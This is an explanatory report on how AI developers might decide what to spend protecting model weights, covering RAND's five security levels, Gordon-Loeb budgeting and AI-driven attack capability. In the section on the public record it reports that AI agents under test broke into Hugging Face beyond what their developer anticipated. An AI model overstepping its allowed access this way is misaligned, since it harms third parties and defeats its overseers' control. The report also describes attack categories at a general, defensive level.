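# How AI developers should decide how much to spend on protecting model weights

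## What is protected, from whom, and why its worth is hard to state

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold a trained AI model's abilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Each therefore has to decide how well to guard the weights, and against which thieves: criminals, rival companies, its own staff or foreign intelligence services. Stronger protection costs money and slows the work of building and selling models. Security departments usually decide by comparing the cost of a measure with the loss it prevents. That method works poorly here because part of the loss is a small and poorly known chance of catastrophe, and most of that harm would fall on people outside the company.

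### What a thief gets

A language model starts as a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, which at first are more or less random. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the program and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The finished model answers a question by combining the question's words with those numbers in an order set by its architecture, the structure the developer chose before training.

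RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts about the security of weights. It singled out weights because they condense everything that went into the model. Reproducing a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, a vast collection of text and a good deal of know-how about training, but someone who copies the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND estimated that the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words), or less than seven dollars for a million words of output. The architecture is hard to keep secret because many employees need to know it, an engineer can memorise it and leave, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

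Running the model is cheap only for someone with access to suitable hardware. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) fill terabytes of storage and will not run on a laptop. A state or a large company has data centres that can run them, but a lone criminal would have to rent the hardware or sell the weights to someone who has it.

A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, but stolen weights work for as long as someone keeps the file, and the developer cannot switch them off, correct them or find out how many more copies exist. Safeguards outside the weights, such as filters that screen requests, staff who look for abuse and the power to close an account, no longer protect a stolen copy. Other safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, are trained into the weights, but a thief can remove them with further training. That may be why sources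 differ slightly on this point. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a thief could run a stolen model without some of its safeguards, while Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, that stolen weights could run without any.

A developer cannot keep the file offline, because customers use the model at all hours. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way of scrambling weights in a chip's memory, says this leaves the weights exposed because the same unchanged file serves millions of requests on rented chips and in shared data centres in many places. The file's size helps the defender somewhat, since terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document.

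### The parts of the loss

The cost of training is the easiest part to put a figure on, because chips, electricity and salaries all have market prices. RAND repeats reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of leading closed models in the hundreds of millions. But a thief who copies the weights leaves the developer with the model it paid for, so the training bill measures what the thief saves more than what the victim loses. Adding the bill to the lost profit would count the same money twice, since the developer was relying on that profit to pay it back. The figure is still a rough guide to how much a thief with its own data centres might spend on stealing instead of training. A thief who could not train such a model at any price might spend more.

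Lost profit is what the developer would have earned if nobody else had the model. *CloakLM* takes the strongest view, that a competitor can serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost, which removes the original provider's advantage entirely. This seems too strong, because the competitor still pays for computing power, customers in many countries would hesitate to buy from a known thief, and the developer will often have a better model on sale within the year. Markets put a price on a developer's future earnings through its sales and the value of its shares, but they don't show what fraction of those earnings a theft would remove.

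A theft can also cost a developer its lead over rivals, and cost a country its lead over other countries. The developer's loss eventually shows up in its profits, but the country's loss has no market price. It is also unclear how much of the lead depends on the weights, because rivals can narrow it through distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training their own model on them, without access to the weights. American security agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this systematically (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Two months later, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, American capabilities are plainly worth taking,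 but even perfect protection of the weights would preserve only part of the lead. A developer that assumes it would preserve all of the lead will overspend.

External harm is damage to people other than the developer. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A thief would leave those safeguards behind or strip them out. More recently, American officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had each built software able to break certain encryption standards (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The officials did not regard this as an immediate or widespread threat, according to ynet. If such a tool were misused, however, the victims would be banks, governments and their customers.

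This harm has no market price, because nobody buys or sells a slightly smaller chance of an epidemic. A developer whose stolen model contributed to an epidemic would probably pay for only a small part of the damage. RAND argues that when a company has duties beyond its own finances, a security team that plans alone can make mistakes that harm others. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call for public investment in measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Some of them work for firms that sell AI security and would gain from such spending, as they disclose, though the argument does not depend on who makes it.

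External harm also varies from model to model. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a stolen one adds little danger. RAND leaves out models with published weights, since guarding a particular copy no longer has a point.

### The public record

Most discussions of the subject mention two leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later a copy was circulating on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as a case in which one of the most capable models of its time "was irreversibly leaked". Both are poor guides to what a spy would do, because the leaks seem to have come from people who already had permission to hold the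 weights, and everyone could see the result within days.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright theft as of December 2025. This still appears to be true of the leading developers' models a year later. In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, too low to stop a highly capable state. Mehta's account of that report describes a weakness but mentions no theft.

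Smaller companies' models have fared worse. In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a firm that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. The intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to a company statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) specifies that the incomplete models were unfinished weights belonging to a few customers. The claim that nobody has ever broken in and reached private weights is therefore out of date. The group wanted money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), and 杨 describes its aim as stealing access to models for resale, so it seems to have reached the weights incidentally. Part of the intrusion came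 through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, which supports the concern in *CloakLM* about weights on other people's hardware.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's openly published models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test, acting in ways OpenAI had not anticipated. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the episode to argue for stronger rules on sharing information. As the title indicates, a company may be free not to report such an incident.

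That is one reason why the lack of recorded thefts proves little. Another is that copying leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. A state that steals a model also has good reason to use it secretly. Intruders whom American officials later linked to China had access to the Starwood hotel chain's reservation system from 2014 until Starwood's owner, Marriott, found them in 2018. Large technology companies are vulnerable too, and Bengio and colleagues cite an infiltration of Microsoft's email. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes a few advanced state methods on the word of several experts, because there was no public evidence that anyone had used them.

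Hearing of no theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose an analyst starts by putting the chance that some state copied a given model last year at 10%, and thinks that one such theft in five would have come to light by now. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 8%. If nine thefts in ten came to light, hearing nothing would lower it to about 1%. Hearing nothing therefore mostly leaves people with the estimates they started with, which differ widely.

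### Putting a number on the loss

The usual way to combine chance and damage is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. In an invented example, a developer faces a 5% chance of theft each year and would lose $2 billion of its own money if a theft happened, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. If one theft in a thousand led to a disaster that cost other people $5 trillion, the chance of that disaster in any year would be one in 20,000. The expected external harm would be $250 million a year, more than twice the developer's own expected loss.

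A very small chance of a very large harm, like this one, is called a tail risk, after the thin end of a probability curve where rare and extreme outcomes lie. In the example, almost every year passes without a disaster, yet the disaster accounts for most of the expected loss.

If a new security measure halves the chance of theft, it saves the developer an average of $50 million a year and society as a whole $175 million. If the measure costs $100 million, a company that counts only its own losses will turn it down, even though it is worth the price to society. Gekker and colleagues want public money to fill this gap.

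The weak point of this calculation is the "one in a thousand" figure, which nobody has the data to estimate. If the true figure is one in a hundred, the expected external harm rises to $2.5 billion a year. If it is one in ten thousand, the harm falls to $25 million and the developer's own loss matters more. Reasonable people could hold either view, and the right budget differs greatly between them.

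The problem gets worse if the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the likelihood of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. If a $50 trillion disaster is a tenth as likely as the $5 trillion one, it adds another $250 million to the expected loss. A disaster ten times larger again, and again a tenth as likely, would add the same amount, so the total depends on the largest disaster one assumes is possible. With a thin tail, the $50 trillion disaster might be a thousand times less likely than the $5 trillion one. It would then add only $2.5 million, and a planner could safely ignore it. A planner who has never seen any of these disasters cannot easily tell which kind of tail the distribution has.

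### The decision

A developer chooses a level of stringency, meaning how strong an attacker it intends its security to stop and how much money, speed and convenience it will give up to do so. Money may not be the hardest of these to give up. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach. Such measures could slow the development of models, as Mehta notes, so a developer trying to protect its lead may lose some of it.

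A developer has to decide which attackers to protect against, and how much money, speed and convenience to give up for that protection. There are several ways to decide. RAND defines five tiers of attacker and matches a level of defence to each. A company can instead use a model by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb to calculate how much spending its own expected loss justifies. The economists Martin Weitzman, William Nordhaus and Charles Jones have examined what a society should pay to avoid a catastrophe whose probability nobody knows well. Critics of American counter-terrorism spending calculate how much risk a measure would have to remove to justify its cost. For nuclear plants, a regulator specifies the attacker that every operator must be able to defeat, and a law on AI could do the same. Anthropic requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Insider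 controls limit what any one person or AI agent with access can take. A developer can also prepare the strongest level of defence before any model needs it, on the view that building it afterwards would take too long.

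## RAND's five security levels: matching defences to attackers

A developer can choose its level of protection by deciding which attackers it wants to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It pairs each tier with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the defences a developer would probably need to stop an attacker of that strength.

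RAND wanted a common scale because general security standards, such as the US government's NIST Cybersecurity Framework, had moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. RAND considers this reasonable for an organisation that mainly risks its own money. But outsiders would bear much of the harm from a theft of model weights. If two AI developers both described their security as robust but meant very different things, those outsiders could not tell which developer to worry about.

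### The five tiers of attacker

RAND defines each tier by the effort behind a single operation. Its names for the tiers, such as "amateur attempts", are only examples, and the definition takes precedence where the two conflict.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
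| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have the reverse |
| OC4, standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
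| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The budgets understate what a state can do, because it can reuse many tools it has already paid for. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by the cost of building an attack from scratch.

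RAND's OC3 tier includes both a disgruntled researcher and a criminal gang of ten. They have little in common, but RAND groups them because a developer must invest about as much to stop one as the other. A developer at SL3 needs the defences against both.

### From attack methods to defences

RAND's evidence came mainly from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts. Six came from national security work in government and six from the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked for leading developers, and two specialised in insider threats. More than half therefore knew first-hand how strict security would affect daily work at an AI developer. This experience was useful, but it may also have made some of them reluctant to recommend the strictest measures.

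With the experts' help and a search of published cases, RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
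- human intelligence, which means using people inside or close to the company

RAND listed a method if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each tier, from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The imagined victim is an average technology company with defences at about SL1. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more attacks are needed to reach them.

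These scores are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND used what it calls a "center of mass" of their opinions, and overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible for a tier whose members had already carried it out. RAND also describes the attacker both as an arbitrary member of the tier and as the member best able to carry out the attack. In a tier as mixed as OC3, the choice between those descriptions could change a score substantially.

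The scores feed a simple rule. A defence against a given method enters at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that method. If OC1 and OC2 score 1 and OC3 scores 3, the defence enters at SL3 and remains in every level above it. Counting the methods in RAND's table gives these totals:

| Tier | Methods scoring above 1 | New at this tier | Methods scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
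| OC1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| OC3 | 29 | 14 | 2 |
| OC4 | 37 | 8 | 9 |
| OC5 | 38 | 1 | 20 |

The largest jump comes at OC3, where human intelligence first becomes feasible. RAND highlights the eight methods that become feasible at OC4, because a company used to dealing with criminals may never have planned for them.

OC5 attackers have only one method that OC4 attackers lack. The main difference is that they succeed more reliably. The rule therefore can't explain why SL5 is so much stricter than SL4. That gap comes from the experts' views, which RAND gathered in rounds of discussion, about how well each defence works and how many defences should back each other up.

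The 20% cut-off also doesn't account for repeated attempts. A method that works one time in ten scores 1, and the rule treats it as infeasible. Yet an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the overall chance, but its scores describe a single operation.

### What each level adds

A developer at SL1 keeps the weights on internal systems, encrypts them as well as it can, records who opens them and requires multi-factor authentication at login. RAND advises buying security products at this stage, because a company that builds its own is more likely to introduce flaws than to remove them. SL1 reliably stops only the least capable attackers.

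SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice, applied everywhere. The developer stores weights only on a limited number of monitored servers, never on laptops. It hires outsiders to test its defences and keeps qualified staff on call at all times. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a developer at this level.

At SL3 the developer assumes that the attacker has an unexpected advantage. The attacker may be an employee, may hold a zero-day (a software flaw that its maker does not know about or has not fixed), or may have studied the system for longer than its builders did. Much of the work is removing anything an attacker could use. Staff reach the weights only through simple programs that make copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer also sets up decoys to expose intruders and checks its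 whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. SL3 is the first level with two independent security layers, so an attacker who defeats one still faces the other.

At SL4 the developer relies on specialised hardware rather than software at the most critical points. One device limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to leave, which gives the defenders time to notice. The developer also uses confidential computing, in which the chip protects the weights even while processing them. It vets its investors, tests employees' integrity and gives its security team the authority to resist pressure from other departments. SL4 has four independent layers of defence, and reduces productivity and convenience much more than SL3 does.

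SL5 has eight layers. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when they are serving customers, and nobody works near them unsupervised. Software and hardware come from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. If a vital service fails and the quickest repair would mean connecting an outside device to the isolated network, the service stays down.

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, but it defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing products, though it has since published a design for purpose-built data centres in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*.

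### Layers and routes

If each layer of defence stops nine attacks in ten and the layers are fully independent, two layers let through one attack in 100, four let through one in 10,000 and eight let through one in 100 million. Real layers will do much worse, because they share staff, suppliers and software. An attacker who takes over an administrator's account that opens all eight layers gets past them all at once. Extra layers still help, which is partly why RAND asks for more layers, as well as better ones, against states. A state with a large stock of zero-days has a fair chance of defeating any single layer.

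Each layer of defence protects only against attacks that must pass through it, and RAND notes that attacks from different categories can often reach the weights independently. A developer might guard its main copy perfectly and still have the weights stolen because someone left a less secure copy elsewhere. The criminals who broke into Fireworks AI got in partly through an outside cloud provider.

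Suppose an attacker has three routes to the weights, with a 10% chance of success on each of the first two and 50% on the third. An attacker who tries all three has about a 60% chance of getting in. Halving the chance on both of the first two routes lowers the total only to 55%, while halving it on the third alone lowers the total to 39%. An attacker who can try only once will pick the third route, so spending on the other two does not reduce the risk from that attacker.

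Developers need to budget for all of a level's defences together. A developer that pays for SL5 isolation but leaves its supply chain at SL2 still has only SL2 protection against anyone able to attack through suppliers. This matters most against states, which can use nearly every route of attack. A developer defending against a lone hacker who cannot plant a spy has little reason to spend money on finding one.

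RAND therefore advises developers to finish one level before paying for the next. It makes an exception for developers that must move up several levels within a few years, because some of the stronger measures take so long to build that work on them has to start early.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including states. At the other, some claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

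A developer that moves from SL3 to SL5 gives up a great deal of speed and convenience. It gains nothing in return if the first group is right, and at least nothing against the strongest attackers if the second group is right. SL5 is worthwhile against those attackers only if the truth is somewhere in between. RAND's benchmarks are based on that middle view, which seems the most likely of the three, but the interviews could not establish it.

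The scores show the same pattern, with far more agreement about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. One reason may be that experts outside government have little evidence about top-tier state attacks. Many of RAND's national security experts said that the great majority of those they knew about had never become public. Anyone who relies on published cases will therefore underestimate what states can do, and people with secret knowledge cannot share it.

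The most disputed measures at SL4 and SL5 were those expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. The experts disagreed about how few employees should have access to the weights, and about limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Supporters called such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while opponents thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate use. A developer could settle part of this dispute for itself by measuring how much data leaves these systems during normal work.

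RAND also found that experts agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which matter most. A developer that cannot afford a whole level therefore cannot tell from the list which measures it could most safely drop. The experts did agree strongly that modern, well-run basic infrastructure makes every other defence work better, and that confidential computing was the most promising next step.

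### The question left to the developer

RAND states that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required", so they do not determine whether a particular model needs SL3 or SL5. They help a developer that has already decided which attackers to stop, and an outsider checking whether its defences are roughly strong enough.

RAND took the same position two years later. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the scheme to the ideas behind AI models, such as new training techniques. They kept the five levels and described what an organisation would probably need to protect something against an attacker of a given strength. They did not try to judge whether that protection is worth its price, which depends on the asset, the likely attackers and the future of AI. They suggest that a developer could reasonably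 choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its ideas if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights.

RAND's levels in effect turn the question of how much to spend into the question of which attackers to stop. This helps because a board of directors can discuss whether it wants to stop criminals or foreign intelligence services more easily than it can discuss hardware limits on data transfer. But a developer does not choose who attacks it. A state that wants the model will try to steal it whether the developer has built SL2 or SL4, so a developer that stops at SL3 accepts that a determined state could probably take the weights.

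To decide whether that is acceptable, the developer would need to know how likely a state is to try, how much harm would follow and what SL4 would cost. RAND says that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, but it doesn't price the measures it lists. Two developers with similar models could therefore both understand the study correctly and still choose different levels. Likewise, security assessments that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 indicate which attackers the two companies could stop, but showing that they should be able to stop more requires a further argument.

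### When skilled attack becomes cheap

RAND measures attackers by their people, time and money, and AI is changing what attackers can do with those resources. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, the hardest of its simulated company networks. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and followed many of the recommended practices for cyber defence. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak path for the models to find.

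AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a test network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, released earlier, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an even older model, failed every time. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

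The price had fallen quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI test, an attack on a small and weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated the cost at roughly $2,900 to $3,500 per success. A human expert was still cheaper and could do the same job in 14 hours for $1,750 to $2,625. Eight months later, a typical success against a much harder network cost about a twentieth of Bowley's estimate for the model, though this ratio is approximate because the two costs were calculated differently.

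A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra fits easily within OC1, which allows several days and $1,000. That does not make every amateur with a credit card equal to a professional team. Four conditions made the test easier than a real theft:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that lead the public version to refuse such work.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- Nobody was defending the network while the attack was under way.
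- The models had to break into a company network, which is a shorter job than finding terabytes of weights and carrying them out unnoticed.

The absence of defenders probably matters most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports separate tests by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 study. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, which Zero Energy did not test, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. RAND's higher levels rely heavily on watching for intruders, and the AISI result is weaker evidence against that monitoring than against the fixed barriers.

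GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards will hold back some attackers for a while. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to defeat them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can also download open-weight models and run them without outside filters. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI's tests put those models about four months behind the frontier in hacking ability. On the easier simulated network, they were about seven months behind. If those gaps hold, an open-weight model could match Astra in the first half of 2027. AISI has cautioned that earlier gaps do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

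#### What happens to the tiers

RAND classes an operation as OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals working for several months. The definition does not require the professionals to be human, so one person directing many AI agents could qualify. RAND's labels and budgets are less reliable than its definitions, because a developer can no longer infer from a small budget, or from a gang's lack of experts, that an attacker belongs in a low tier. A developer that chose SL3 because it worried only about criminals would have to reassess what criminals can do.

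Zero-days are the clearest example of the problem. In 2024 the experts scored attackers' ready access to large numbers of zero-days at 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4. RAND marked seven of its 38 methods as likely to change very rapidly, but none of the seven involved zero-days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic said in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of zero-days. RAND asks for four independent layers at SL4 because states hold many zero-days. If criminals can find similar numbers, SL3 needs four layers for the same reason.

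Other differences between the tiers will last longer. Of the eight methods that become feasible only at OC4, three involve physical access and two involve human intelligence operations. An AI agent can help plan such operations, but somebody still has to enter the building or win an employee's trust. States also keep their legal cover and their power to intercept communications. AI seems to be narrowing the gap in technical skill between tiers much more than the gaps in these other resources. It will also strengthen states, which can run far more agents than a gang.

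Cheap attacks also make the 20% cut-off harder to justify. At $168 an attempt, ten attempts cost $1,680, well within an OC2 budget. A method that works one time in ten then becomes practical, even though RAND's rule would leave the defence against it to a higher level. The attempts would not be fully independent, because a defender who notices the first can block the rest, which again makes detection more valuable.

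Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less sophisticated than Zero Energy might suggest. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI had made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. This suggests that developers will first face many more attacks of the kinds that SL1 and SL2 already cover, with less time to correct a mistake.

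#### What happens to the list of controls

Some controls on a fixed list lose value faster than others. Those that work by making an attack laborious become less useful when an AI agent can do the labour for a few dollars. A complicated internal network, for instance, may slow down a human intruder more than an AI agent. Other controls limit what even a successful intruder can do. A hardware cap on outgoing data works however clever the attacker is, provided that the device has no flaw. Removing a connection to the internet has a similar advantage. The measures that experts disputed most in 2024, because they are so inconvenient, may therefore include some of those that stay effective longest.

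Controls that depend on timing need updated time limits. RAND asks for "very frequent" software updates at SL3. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. A developer that updated its software every week might have met RAND's wording in 2024 but would fall short of that advice now. RAND expected its benchmarks to need correction, so this does not count against its method, but a certificate that a developer reached SL3 in a given year would soon lose much of its value.

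#### Defenders have the same tools

Defenders can also use these models to find and fix flaws before a thief exploits them, and some already do. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test version of its own research platform for flaws, and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Anthropic gave software companies early access to Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their products. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, received more than a thousand security fixes in a single month, according to a speech by the NCSC's chief executive reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

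The same speech nonetheless predicted an unprecedented rise in the number of incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technical chiefs, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This may be because an attacker's agent can try something reckless, fail and try again, while a defender's agent that changes a live system without permission may shut down the service it is supposed to protect. People therefore have to spend time checking the defender's agent's work. Defenders also have to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only a few.

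AI developers are better placed than most defenders, such as banks and hospitals. They usually have the strongest models months before anyone else and can use them to attack their own networks before release. They also employ people who understand the models, and can afford to run thousands of agents at once. For attacks that depend on software flaws in the developer's own systems, the reply may well be right. It is weaker for flaws in products the developer buys, because the developer can report those flaws but often cannot fix them. It is weaker still for attacks that rely on physical access or human intelligence. The developer's advantage also lasts only until someone else has an equally strong model. A thief who copied the newest model could use it, without its safeguards, to search for flaws the developer had missed.

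## A company's own calculation: the Gordon–Loeb model applied to stolen weights

In 2002, the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model that addresses a question RAND leaves open, whether stopping a given attacker is worth the cost. In the model, a company keeps spending on security until another dollar would reduce its expected losses by less than a dollar, and the total spent up to that point is its budget.

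### The model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, describe a company that wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list, a strategic plan or, in this case, a file of weights. The model has four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds nothing to its existing security.
- L, the loss, is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks.
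- z is the extra money the company spends on security.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds once the company has spent z.

With no extra spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers it to S(z, v) × L, so the company's net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that the chance approaches zero without ever reaching it. A company should therefore keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens where −(dS/dz) × L = 1. Beyond that point, each extra dollar saves less than a dollar. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing.

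The rule depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, so a company should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. Gordon and Loeb give an example with a loss of $400,000 in which spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. If no defence can seriously hinder the strongest states, as some of RAND's experts believed, then by the same reasoning a developer should spend its money on stopping other attackers.

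### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result concerns the size of the budget. They proved that the best spending is always less than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, for two families of breach function:

- S = v/(az + 1)^b, where a is positive and b is at least 1
- S = v^(az + 1), where a is positive

In both families, *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. The ceiling is often lower than 37%. In the first family it is 25% when *b* = 1 and about 30% when *b* = 2, and it approaches 37% only as *b* becomes very large. A manager who used 37% as a target would therefore usually overspend.

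The mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge later extended the result, independently proving that the ceiling holds whenever S is log-convex in spending (Ebel and Mitra, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, 2022). Log-convexity means that each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the one before it.

To see why, suppose the company stops after spending z dollars, when the remaining expected loss is R. The last dollar reduced the loss by one dollar, a proportion of about 1/R. Every earlier dollar reduced it by at least that proportion, so the loss must have started at R × e^(z/R) or more. Spending as a share of the starting loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which never exceeds 1/e.

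Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model was "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic, as the theft of model weights could be. The model assumes that a company is indifferent between a certain loss of $1 billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the second, and Gordon and Loeb note that the best budget rises with risk aversion. In that respect, the model's budgets for protecting weights will be too low.

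### An invented budget for a developer

Every number in this example is invented. A developer believes its weights have a 20% chance of being stolen each year under its present security. A theft would cost the company $10 billion. The breach function is the simplest in Gordon and Loeb's first family, S = v/(az + 1), with a equal to 1 per $100 million.

The first $100 million halves the chance of theft to 10% and saves $1 billion in expected loss. The second lowers the chance to 6.7% and saves $333 million. The third lowers it to 5% and saves $167 million. The fourth lowers it to 4% and saves exactly what it costs, so the best stopping point lies somewhere within that fourth $100 million. For this function the stopping rule gives

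z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

Here avL is 20 and its square root is about 4.47, so the best budget is about $347 million a year.

Suppose that a theft could also lead to a catastrophe that costs the world $10 trillion. If one theft in a thousand had that result, this risk would add $10 billion to L. The table shows how the budget changes with that probability.

| Chance of catastrophe after a theft | L | Best yearly spending | Remaining chance of theft | Spending as a share of expected loss |
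|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $10 billion | $347 million | 4.5% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $11 billion | $369 million | 4.3% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 billion | $532 million | 3.2% | 13% |
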